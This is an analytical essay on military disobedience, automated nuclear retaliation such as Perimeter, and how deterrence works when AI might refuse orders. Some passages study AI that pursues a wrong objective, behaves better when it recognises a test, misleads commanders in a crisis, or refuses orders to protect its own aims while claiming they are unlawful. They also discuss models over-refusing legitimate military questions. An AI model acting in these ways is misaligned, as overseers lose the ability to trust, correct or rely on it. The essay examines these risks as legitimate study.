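Meanwhile, American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Maritime Executive describes the Soviet captains' instructions for using this weapon as vague, and says that a separate officer held the keys and slept beside the torpedo. A National Security Archive text reposted by Daily Kos (2003) says more specifically that the submarine's crew could use the torpedo if an attack holed the hull.

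Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio interception team, says the crisis occurred under water. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes temperatures of at least 45°C inside, men fainting in the bad air, and a captain, Valentin Savitsky, who could not reach Moscow. In Orlov's account, Savitsky shouted after an especially heavy explosion that war might already have begun, and ordered the torpedo made ready. He then controlled his temper, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

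Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine and was not aboard, places the incident on the surface. In the version he gave the National Security Archive (2022), Savitsky mistook American signals for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so the captain could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called him back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, in 1997. He described a captain blinded by searchlights and confused by gunfire, but did not mention an order to prepare the torpedo or his own part in stopping it.

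Peace News reports that the historian Serhii Plokhy drew on the memories of two more officers from the boat, who agreed that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared and then changed his mind. Counting Orlov, three men aboard have said that Savitsky gave the order, so he probably did. It is much less certain how close he came to firing. The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed the World* notes that the warhead needed preparation and that some people attribute the order to a moment's anger.

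It is also unclear whether firing would have been disobedience, because a captain who believed that war had begun might have thought he already had permission. US officials did not know about the incident at the time, so they inferred nothing from it. If the torpedo had exploded, Kennedy's advisers would have had to interpret a nuclear attack on the US Navy a few hours after deciding that Russian crews do not fire by accident.

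### Petrov and Jackson

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the computers reported one American missile and then four more. His job was to tell his superiors about any attack. He judged the alarm false because the system was new, ground radar showed nothing, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors about it at the time, so nobody can be sure how far he disobeyed.

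Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Bruce Blair thought that Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated if he had reported an attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Soviet nuclear forces, counts at least three more layers of assessment above Petrov's centre and believes that Moscow would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory. The United States could not have inferred anything from the incident at the time, because the story became public only in the 1990s. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for not filling in the log.

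General Michael Jackson, the British commander of NATO's Kosovo force, openly refused an order in June 1999. As NATO troops prepared to enter Kosovo after the alliance's air war against Yugoslavia, about 200 Russian peacekeepers drove in from Bosnia and occupied Pristina airfield. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander, feared that Russia would fly in reinforcements and take a sector for itself, so he ordered Jackson to block the runway. Jackson told Clark that he would not start a third world war for him.

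NATO governments could overrule alliance orders to their own troops, and London backed Jackson. Neighbouring countries had closed their airspace to Russian transport planes, so the reinforcements never came. Russia later accepted a role in the peacekeeping force. To Moscow, the open runway would have looked much like an alliance decision. The Russian march may also have lacked full authority. Russia's foreign minister called it a mistake and promised a withdrawal, but the troops stayed and President Yeltsin promoted the general who led them.

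### How a subordinate's act becomes policy

A rival has good reason to treat a subordinate's act as policy, because armies mostly act on orders and a government that had ordered an attack might deny it. Anderson finds that historians do the same when they write that "Japan" took Manchuria and infer that Japan must have wanted to. Stimson avoided this mistake, but he could still address his demands only to Tokyo.

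Governments also endorse actions they did not order, and the rival's response seems to affect whether they do. In 1919 a group of Italian soldiers, led by the poet Gabriele D'Annunzio, seized the Adriatic port of Fiume without permission. As in Japan, the public approved and the government feared the consequences of backing down. But Italy's wartime allies refused to accept the seizure, and Rome gave up the city by treaty the following year. Anderson attributes the different outcomes in Japan and Italy mainly to the danger from other great powers.

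These two cases weakly suggest that a victim who excuses an unauthorised attack can make the attacker's government more likely to keep the gains. But pressure can backfire. In 1931 the State Department feared that an imposed commission of inquiry would unite Japan behind its army, according to a message in the forum post *90 years ago today.... (9-18-31)* (2021).

### Why the remembered refusals mislead

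Petrov, Jackson and Arkhipov are famous because their disobedience turned out well. Refusals that merely weakened an army seldom become well known, so the famous cases make disobedience look wise.

Suppose officers receive 1,000 orders, of which 980 are sound and 20 would be disastrous. They refuse 49 of the sound orders (5%) and 10 of the disastrous ones (50%). Only 10 of the 59 refusals, or 17%, are right. If historians remember all 10 good refusals but only two of the mistaken ones, a reader will conclude that officers who refuse are right 83% of the time.

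Refusing orders can be harmful. In 1917, after a failed offensive, soldiers in about half of the French army's divisions refused to attack. France largely hid this from the Germans, who missed the opportunity. The evidence for a famous case can also be weaker than its reputation suggests. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported that in 2002 the director of the National Security Archive told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", but accounts still conflict on what Arkhipov did.

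Records of unauthorised attacks have the opposite bias. Anderson's 55 cases include only territory that the state kept, because governments often reject a subordinate's conquest quietly and leave little trace of it. The cases therefore cannot show how often governments adopt such acts.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The officers in these cases had motives others could understand. Ishiwara wanted an empire, Savitsky thought he was under attack, and Jackson feared a war with Russia. Tokyo also had some warning, and the emperor questioned the war minister about army discipline a week before Mukden. An AI's wrong objective may be an accident of training, like the coin agent's habit of running to the right, and its commanders and rivals might not think to look for it. On the other hand, an AI would not act without authorisation because it panicked in bad air or wanted a medal.

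Fear of punishment did little to restrain the Mukden plotters. They attacked early because an inspector was coming, and afterwards Tokyo rewarded them. Inukai Tsuyoshi, who became prime minister that December, worried that officers would learn to expect approval after the fact. Engineers can retrain or delete a disobedient model, but the threat of this would deter it only if it cared what happened to itself or its plans. Retraining has an advantage over a court martial because it can correct every copy at once.

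AI-run forces might leave less time to intervene than people had in these crises. Tokyo sent its order to halt nearly 20 hours after the explosion at Mukden, when both cities had already fallen. Kennedy could put off his decision overnight. In Ketov's account, a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov the few seconds he needed to intervene. AI-run forces might do comparable damage in minutes, and a rival's automated forces might respond just as fast.

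American forces drove three Soviet submarines to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis, and each carried a nuclear torpedo. As far as anyone knows, only one captain called for his to be readied. If copies of one AI model had been in the captains' place, their failures would have been correlated, so all of them might have done so, or none. Petrov, who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, believed that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack if they had been on shift. Copies of a single model would make much the same judgment on every shift, which is reassuring only if the model judges as well as Petrov did.

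Investigators can question a human culprit, but they often learn little. B-59's commanders left the incident out of their report to Moscow and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. After Mukden, the League of Nations' investigators rejected Japan's plea of self-defence, but Papers Past's *Manchurian Dispute* reports that they did not rule out that the officers on the spot had believed they were defending themselves. An AI may leave detailed records, and engineers can put a copy through the same situation thousands of times. However, a model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it did in the field, and a rival will see the results only if the AI's owner shares them.

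A government that wants to disown an attack can also dismiss or imprison the officer responsible, which its rival can see and understand. Withdrawing a software version is a much smaller sacrifice, so the rival has less reason to believe that the government regrets the attack.

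## Automatic retaliation, from the Soviet Perimeter system to AI launch authority

In a decapitation strike, an attacker kills a country's leaders in the first minutes of a war. The attacker might then escape retaliation even if all of that country's missiles survive, because nobody is left to order a launch. The United States relied on other commanders to guard against this. Eisenhower gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, and from 1961 to 1990 the Air Force kept a general in the air day and night who could take over if headquarters stopped responding. The Soviet Union automated part of the response with a system called Perimeter.

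### How Perimeter works

Moscow's fear of decapitation grew as American submarine-launched missiles became accurate enough to destroy command posts. A missile fired from the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, but one from a submarine off the Soviet coast might have left the leadership only a few minutes. Engineers began developing Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", in 1974, and it entered service in January 1985. Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, described most of the sequence, and the journalist David Hoffman described the bunker at the end of it:

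1. The system normally lies dormant. In a crisis, a senior official switches it on.
2. It monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs that a nuclear weapon has exploded on the country's soil.
3. If it registers an explosion, it checks for working communication links to the General Staff. If the links are up and no further sign of attack comes for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, because officials who could order a counterattack are presumably alive.
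4. If the links are dead, it passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The crew, three officers in Hoffman's account, decides whether to launch small command rockets. These carry radio transmitters and broadcast the order to missiles, bombers and, through relays, submarines.

The Perimeter system checks whether a bomb has gone off and whether the General Staff is out of reach, and people decide whether to launch. The system follows fixed rules and involves no AI in the modern sense.

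The United States also had command rockets. From 1967 to 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System used a few Minuteman missiles that carried transmitters instead of warheads. According to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a person had to activate the system before it would deliver the launch order automatically. It had no sensors to detect an attack and no way to determine that the leaders were dead. It could only transmit an order someone had given, whereas Perimeter could also pass the authority to give one to someone new.

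### How automatic it was

Retired Soviet officials contradicted one another about whether missile launch was automatic when an American defence contractor interviewed them in the early 1990s. Varfolomei Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically when its sensors registered an attack. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party adviser on arms policy, agreed that the system was operational but said it was not completely automatic. General Andrian Danilevich said the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a leading missile institute, also said it had been rejected, and that Korobushin had advised against it.

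All the accounts except Korobushin's are consistent if there were two designs, a fully automatic one that the Soviet leadership rejected and a crewed one that it accepted. Bruce Blair came to call Perimeter semi-automatic, and Pavel Podvig also says it needs a human decision.

Perimeter's present condition is uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was working. In 2018 a former chief of staff of the same forces warned that the system might become ineffective once the United States left the treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about whether Moscow ever fully deployed it.

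### The case for automating retaliation

Decapitation lowers r in the condition (r − q)L ≥ B, because it makes an order to retaliate less likely even if the weapons survive. Suppose an attacker would gain 40 by destroying its rival's leadership but would lose 1,000 if the rival retaliated, and q is close to zero. Deterrence then needs an r of at least 0.04. If killing the leaders cuts r to 0.03, deterrence fails no matter how many missiles are left. A backup that restores r to 0.7 would make deterrence hold again, so the attacker would no longer have a reason to kill the leaders.

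Yarynich also stressed that Perimeter let leaders who received a doubtful warning switch it on and wait, confident that a real attack would be answered. Otherwise, they would have to choose between launching on what might be a false alarm and risking being killed before they could retaliate. This was a serious advantage, because the Soviet warning system had produced the false alarm that Petrov disbelieved in 1983. On this view, Perimeter lowered q by making Soviet leaders less likely to launch by mistake.

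Perimeter's weak point was that it could be triggered falsely. An explosion and a loss of contact are unlikely to coincide if their causes are unrelated, but a single event can produce both. If a Soviet warhead had detonated by accident near Moscow during a crisis, it could have tripped the sensors and cut the lines, and Perimeter's rules included no check on whose warhead had exploded. The bunker crew might have realized it was Soviet, but they might also have refused to launch after a real attack, so relying on them left the always/never dilemma unresolved. Giving their job to an AI would make Perimeter fully automatic, which Soviet leaders seem to have rejected.

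### Secrecy and rumour

The Soviet government did not announce Perimeter, and the American public learned of it largely from Blair in 1993. A backup adds nothing to deterrence if the adversary has never heard of it. Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* satirized this problem with a doomsday machine that the Soviets had not yet announced. A secret system can still reassure its owner, so it can still provide the benefit that Yarynich described.

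Even a rumour of a backup system may be enough to deter. If the attacker in the example thinks there is one chance in ten that the backup exists, r rises from 0.03 to about 0.1, more than twice what deterrence requires. Publishing the full design would be risky, because an attacker who knew the rules could try to keep a link to the General Staff alive, or fake one, to make the system shut itself down. A state with such a system therefore has good reason to let others know it exists without explaining how it works. Survey experiments have since tested whether people find automated threats more believable.

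In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, used the rumour in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, alluding to the dangers of the "Dead Hand". On 1 August Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev didn't command Russia's forces, and Trump didn't say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons, so neither man had committed himself to much. But the reminder evidently didn't make Trump more cautious in public. If the submarines did move closer to Russia, they shortened the warning time that had worried Perimeter's designers.

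### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving American presidents too little time to respond. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from a predetermined set, and direct forces to carry it out.

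Despite its name, Lowther and McGiffin's proposal differs from Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions on the country's own territory. The speed they wanted is useful mainly if the system acts before the warheads land, which means relying on warning sensors. It would then lose the advantage that Yarynich claimed for Perimeter, that leaders would not have to rush.

The obvious objection is false alarms. Real attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false even with a very good AI. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks for lack of real ones, and that an enemy or a third party might hack it or feed it false signals.

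Suppose a dead hand cut the yearly chance of a decapitation strike from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. By a rough calculation, it would make nuclear war less likely only if it fired by mistake less than about once every 1,100 years. Engineers would need more than 3,300 years of operation without a mistaken launch to show this with 95% confidence. They could run millions of simulations instead, but those would test only the situations somebody had thought to simulate, and an AI that had learned a wrong objective might pass them all.

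The United States also has less need of a dead hand than the proposal implies. Its submarines would survive a surprise attack, so retaliation need not happen within minutes, and the country can protect the chain of command by dispersing people authorised to order it. Those people might die or hesitate, as Lowther and McGiffin could object, but that is a reason to authorise more of them. General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and was promoting AI almost everywhere else, publicly rejected the idea within weeks.

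### Which states would be tempted

Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it should be to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. Automation can add speed and endurance but sacrifices some reliability. A state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first hour may accept that trade, while a more confident state gains little from it. The United States fits this pattern. It chose to put a crew in its B-21 bomber partly because commanders wanted people aboard a plane that might carry nuclear weapons.

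Russia fits only with some adjustment. It has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that could in theory wait for years near an enemy coast. Yet it has one of the world's two largest arsenals, spread across silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and the Soviet arsenal was close to its peak when Perimeter entered service. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its weakness in conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Perimeter also suggests that a state's confidence depends on the weakest part of its second strike, since Soviet leaders had plenty of weapons that would survive an attack but doubted that the order to use them would get through.

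There is no good public evidence that China has automated retaliation, though it had reason to. For decades its arsenal was small, and its submarines must pass through known chokepoints to reach the open ocean. It has publicly endorsed human control and has built more weapons instead. Horowitz allows for this when he notes that larger arsenals may reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. But this makes the theory harder to refute, because an insecure state can either automate or build more weapons.

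North Korea is the closest match, with a small arsenal and a leader who is an obvious target. A law it adopted in September 2022 requires its forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. Pyongyang published the law, as a state would if it wanted the threat to deter. But the wording may refer to officers with standing orders, and nobody outside the country knows whether any machine is involved.

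All three countries are autocracies, which makes the test weaker. Horowitz thinks autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers and want fewer people between themselves and a launch. That would predict much the same behaviour in North Korea. With so few nuclear states, it is hard to tell whether leaders automate because they fear the enemy or because they distrust their own army.

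If Horowitz is right, AI outside the nuclear forces could also push a rival towards automation. Drones that track mobile launchers, or sensors that follow submarines, would reduce the rival's confidence in its second strike. Horowitz doubts that they will work well enough for a disarming attack, because launchers move before a strike arrives and tracking anything at sea is difficult, but a nervous government might automate anyway.

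### What governments have promised

The states with the most secure second-strike forces have been the most willing to promise human control. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that people would remain in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States made a similar promise to keep a "human in the loop" in its Nuclear Posture Review that year.

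In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. The 2024 statement is narrower than the 2022 one because it covers only the decision, not what informs it. The following month, Congress declared in its annual defence act that it is American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it set no penalty. Congress did not pass an earlier bill that would have barred spending on AI that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control.

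The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole, and urged nuclear states to publish doctrines ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use (*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions (*NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). No nuclear-armed state voted for it (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). A more general resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to five, according to the United Nations.

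The United States voted against both resolutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The U.S. delegation objected to the general resolution as a step towards global governance of a critical technology. The vote against the nuclear resolution suggests that nuclear states prefer commitments they have worded themselves. It does not necessarily mean that Washington wants machines to launch missiles, since the resolution covers far more than launch and General Assembly resolutions are rarely binding.

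In 2026 the calls for human control came mainly from states without nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the year's NPT review conference failed to address AI and nuclear weapons. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that all nine of those states had boycotted the meeting. Russia, North Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined either the 2022 statement or the one by Biden and Xi. Horowitz expects insecure states, whose promises would matter most, to be the least willing to sign.

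Nobody can easily verify existing promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. A state could keep officers at every console and still have software that takes over if they stop responding. Until that happened, the system would look the same from outside as one without the software.

### Warning and advice

The Biden–Xi statement would permit a president to decide in ten minutes, seeing only what an AI has selected, because the president would still make "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 statement also covers the information behind a decision, but an officer reading an AI's assessment and passing it on could count as human involvement.

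AI is already moving into this work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Pentagon project to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. It also describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, as saying in March that AI is "now integral" to its mission. The commander was referring to the interpretation of large streams of data, not to launch decisions.

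Better warning could make accidental war less likely, and faster detection would give leaders more time to think. But officers who trust an AI warning system may check its alarms less carefully. Suppose they catch 90% of false alarms when working without AI, but only 20% when a trusted AI presents the alarm as genuine. The share they miss rises from 10% to 80%, so the AI must produce an eighth as many false alarms to keep the number missed the same. These figures are invented, but in experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, which Horowitz cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Some followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

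Horowitz expects this overconfidence to be worst soon after a technology arrives and to fade as users learn its limits, perhaps after a period of trusting it too little. A little excess distrust might be useful in missile warning. Experience will help less if the AI is misaligned, because users learn from mistakes they can see. A misaligned AI adviser could be accurate for years and mislead its commanders only in a crisis that affected its own objective. It could do this without having the authority to launch.

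## Whether a threat is credible if the AI might refuse to carry it out

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because retaliation serves little purpose once deterrence has failed. If an AI trained to avoid mass killing controls the weapons, an adversary has another reason to doubt them, because the AI might refuse the government's order to retaliate.

### Kavka's paradoxes and Gauthier's reply

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. The nation also knows that retaliating would be wrong because, although it would punish the attacker's leaders, it would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race.

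Kavka, an American philosopher, argued that a nation is right to intend to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong, because the intention prevents the attack and, if it works, nobody has to act on it. But he thought a rational and morally good leader cannot form that intention, because nobody can sincerely plan to do something while knowing that the reasons against it will be conclusive when the time comes. He drew the odd conclusions that a good leader might have a duty to become a worse person, say by learning to value revenge above innocent lives, and that a nation already willing to retaliate could be wrong to reform itself.

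Kavka mentions a solution that strategists already knew, which is to hand control to someone known to want revenge or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. A simple machine solves the problem because it has no scruples. An AI that has learned human ethics might behave as if it had scruples, and its owners would then face the same problem as a good leader who cannot form the intention to retaliate. Kavka's point about reform also suggests that training an AI to be more reluctant to kill could be a mistake if that AI controls the weapons that prevent a war.

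The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that retaliation could be rational. Suppose a nuclear attack would do a country 100 units of harm, and retaliating would add another 10 through fallout and a ruined world economy. If the chance of attack is 50% without a threat, the expected harm is 50. If a sincere threat cuts the chance to 5%, the expected harm is 5% of 110, or 5.5. The threat is the better policy, and Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a policy, it is rational to carry it out, even if the attack comes anyway.

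The obvious objection is that after the attack, the country is choosing between losing 100 and losing 110, and can no longer benefit from having made the threat. The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, though he thought only some cases of deterrence raise the paradox. Gauthier later gave up part of the claim. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) argues that it can be rational to keep a costly promise, because someone who makes a useful promise and keeps it may still do better than someone who never promised. But a country that carries out a failed threat ends up worse off than if it had never made one.

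Human leaders can't be sure they will stick to a policy whatever happens, but engineers might be able to build an AI system that will. Researchers would need to run experiments to find out whether current training produces such systems.

### How much doubt a threat can survive

The worry about AI can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A threat deters only if the adversary expects the state's forces to carry it out.
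2. An AI trained to avoid mass killing may refuse to do so.
3. The adversary may find this out.

If all three premises are true, the threat deters less than it would with an obedient force. But the expectation in the first premise can be very weak. In the earlier example, where B = 40 and L = 1,000, the threat deters if retaliation is more than 4% likely. The table separates out the AI's part in r and shows how often the AI would have to obey to deter an adversary that would gain 40.

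| Threat | Adversary's loss (L) | Chance that an order reaches surviving forces | Obedience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation for an attack on the state itself | 1,000 | 50% | 8% |
| Nuclear retaliation for an attack on an ally | 1,000 | 10% | 40% |
| Conventional retaliation | 100 | 50% | 80% |

On these invented figures, a nuclear force could refuse nine orders in ten and still deter an attack on its own country, while a drone force that refused three in ten would not deter a conventional attack. The nuclear force would have to obey more often if the adversary had more at stake. A regime that expects to fall unless it attacks might value success at 400, and the force in the first row would then have to obey 80% of the time to deter it.

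Allies may also be harder to reassure than enemies are to deter. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, used to say that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. An ally that learned the AI might refuse to retaliate might start building its own nuclear weapons long before any enemy was tempted to attack.

### Human beings might refuse too

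For decades, Britain has relied on nuclear deterrence without revealing whether its submarines would retaliate if an attack destroyed the state. Each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. A commander opens the letter only if an attack appears to have destroyed the British state. The options are said to include retaliating, holding fire, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so only the prime minister who wrote them knows what they said.

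Any of these "letters of last resort" may have contained an order for the submarine not to fire. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said that he would have ordered retaliation if he had thought it necessary, but that if he had lived, he would never have forgiven himself. Jeremy Corbyn, as leader of the opposition in 2015, said publicly that he would not use nuclear weapons. The head of the armed forces said it would worry him if someone with that view came to power. His concern was reasonable, because an adversary would no longer have had to guess what was in the letter.

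Crews are another source of doubt about whether a threat would be carried out. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American Air Force major who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Armed forces try to screen out people who might hesitate, but they cannot reproduce a real launch order in training, and no crew has ever received a genuine order to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The possibility that a deterrent might fail for reasons of conscience therefore predates AI, but AI changes how much doubt there is and how easily an adversary could resolve it.

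### How often models decline military requests

Published refusal rates differ widely. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asked about 20 models a little over 500 questions about military conduct. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, for Qwen 3 Next 80B, and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1%. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones, and found outright refusal rates as high as 98.2%. Besides refusing outright, models gave evasive answers to up to 21.3% of requests, depending on the model. US Army and special forces veterans wrote its main set of questions, which covered things soldiers might legitimately need to know.

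The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. Safety training teaches models to decline what sounds like a request for help with violence or terrorism, and a soldier's question about explosives sounds like one. A question about which rules of engagement apply sounds more like a law exam question.

The low figures are less reassuring than they look, because the refusals in *ARMOR 2025* clustered in questions with grave consequences, such as when troops may open fire or how they should treat detainees. If all of a model's refusals fell within the gravest 5% of requests, an overall rate of 1.7% would mean that it refused about a third of them. Nuclear retaliation would be the gravest request. But neither test gave a model control of a weapon, and most of the models in *ARMOR 2025* are now well behind the best models.

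Developers can also make versions of their models for government that refuse fewer requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Anthropic's version for national security customers already had fewer restrictions.

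Refusal also requires the model to recognise what it is being asked to do. Software that calculates a flight path may be unable to tell that the missile carries a nuclear warhead or where it will land. A planning system with information about the whole operation is more likely to refuse, and its refusal would also do the most damage.

### Whether an adversary could find out

An AI is much easier to study than Callaghan's decision, which a spy could have learned only by opening a safe on a submarine. Anyone can question the public version of a model, and a rival that stole a copy of the military version could run it through a simulated war thousands of times. In one simulated crisis, a model's visible restraint encouraged its opponent to attack.

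Suppose a rival thinks a state's AI is equally likely to obey 90% of launch orders or only 1%, for an average of 45.5%. If an order has a 50% chance of reaching the AI, the chance of retaliation, r, is about 23%, far above the 4% needed for deterrence. If the rival then learns that the AI obeys only 1% of orders, r drops to 0.5% and deterrence fails. In this example, the rival's uncertainty preserves deterrence, and it would take very strong evidence of the AI's unreliability to change that.

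A rival may find it hard to get reliable evidence that the AI would refuse to fire. Models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a stolen copy that refused in a simulation might still fire in a war. The military version may differ from the public one, and the state may have replaced it since the theft. If the rival relied on a test result that turned out to be wrong, it could lose its cities. The state can test its own AI at leisure, and if the results are bad, it has a strong reason to fix the problem before anyone else learns of it.

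### Which refusals a state might want

The problem is hard to fix because a state wouldn't want to remove every kind of refusal. An AI might, for example, refuse an order to destroy an enemy port.

An AI may refuse to carry out a threat because it doubts that the order is genuine. Almost any government would want it to stop and check, since a forged order is one of the easiest ways to start an accidental war. But checking causes delay, and if the system rejects orders too readily, an enemy could exploit this by corrupting real messages until they looked false.

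The AI may refuse an order to attack a port because it judges the order unlawful, for instance because the port is full of refugees and has no military use. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders, and most governments at least claim to want them to. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would tell a president if a nuclear order was illegal and then work out what would be legal. Such a refusal weakens deterrence only a little, because the adversary still expects some kind of attack.

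An AI may accept that an order is lawful but refuse it because it judges the order wrong or the likely result too terrible, which is roughly why General Jackson refused to block the runway at Pristina. Governments have less reason to want an AI to refuse on ethical grounds than on legal ones, because the law is written down, while nobody can predict where an AI's ethical judgement will draw the line. Kavka's argument, however, suggests that once deterrence has failed, a decent government might be glad that its AI refused to kill millions of people for nothing, as long as nobody had expected the refusal.

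Finally, the AI may refuse because the attack would interfere with an aim of its own, such as keeping its computers running. If its government lets it refuse unlawful orders, a misaligned AI could hide this motive by claiming that the order is unlawful.

Training can blur these distinctions. If engineers reward a model for obeying thousands of distressing but lawful orders, it may learn to obey distressing orders in general, including an order to fire on its own country's protesters. CNAS describes a similar difficulty with deception, secrecy and the use of force, which military work requires in authorised settings but which must not spread to other settings. A state that trained its AI never to hesitate would raise r against foreign enemies but lose a safeguard against its own leaders.

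### Building AI to follow the law

One proposal would have AI refuse orders only when they are illegal. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the person in charge tells them to break it. They worried mainly that governments and others might use obedient agents to commit crimes that human staff would refuse to.

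A law-following force is attractive for deterrence because a rival could roughly predict what it would do. It would answer an armed attack but refuse to massacre civilians. If rivals believed this, r for lawful retaliation would stay high, and they would be less afraid of an unprovoked atrocity.

It is unclear whether nuclear retaliation is lawful. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the laws of war, but it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. A law-following AI might refuse to destroy a city but agree to destroy missile silos and naval bases. The threat of such a lawful strike could still be enough to deter an adversary. Suppose the adversary would lose 300 in a lawful strike and 1,000 in a strike on its cities, and the AI would obey 95% of lawful orders but only 10% of orders to destroy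 cities. If an order has a 50% chance of getting through, the adversary's expected loss is about 143 under the lawful threat and only 50 under the threat against cities.

The weak point is who interprets the law. If the AI follows whatever the government's lawyers have approved, a leader who controls the lawyers also controls the AI. If the AI interprets the law itself, it may get it wrong or rely on evidence that an enemy has faked, and elected leaders will object that a machine is overruling them.

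### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

A version of that objection reached the American courts in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under a usage policy that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of War asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

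Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that military decisions belonged to the department and said Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation, but that it could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

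Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, replied the next day that the department must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from sensitive defence systems. Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If so, the department's objection was strong, because forces under missile attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception.

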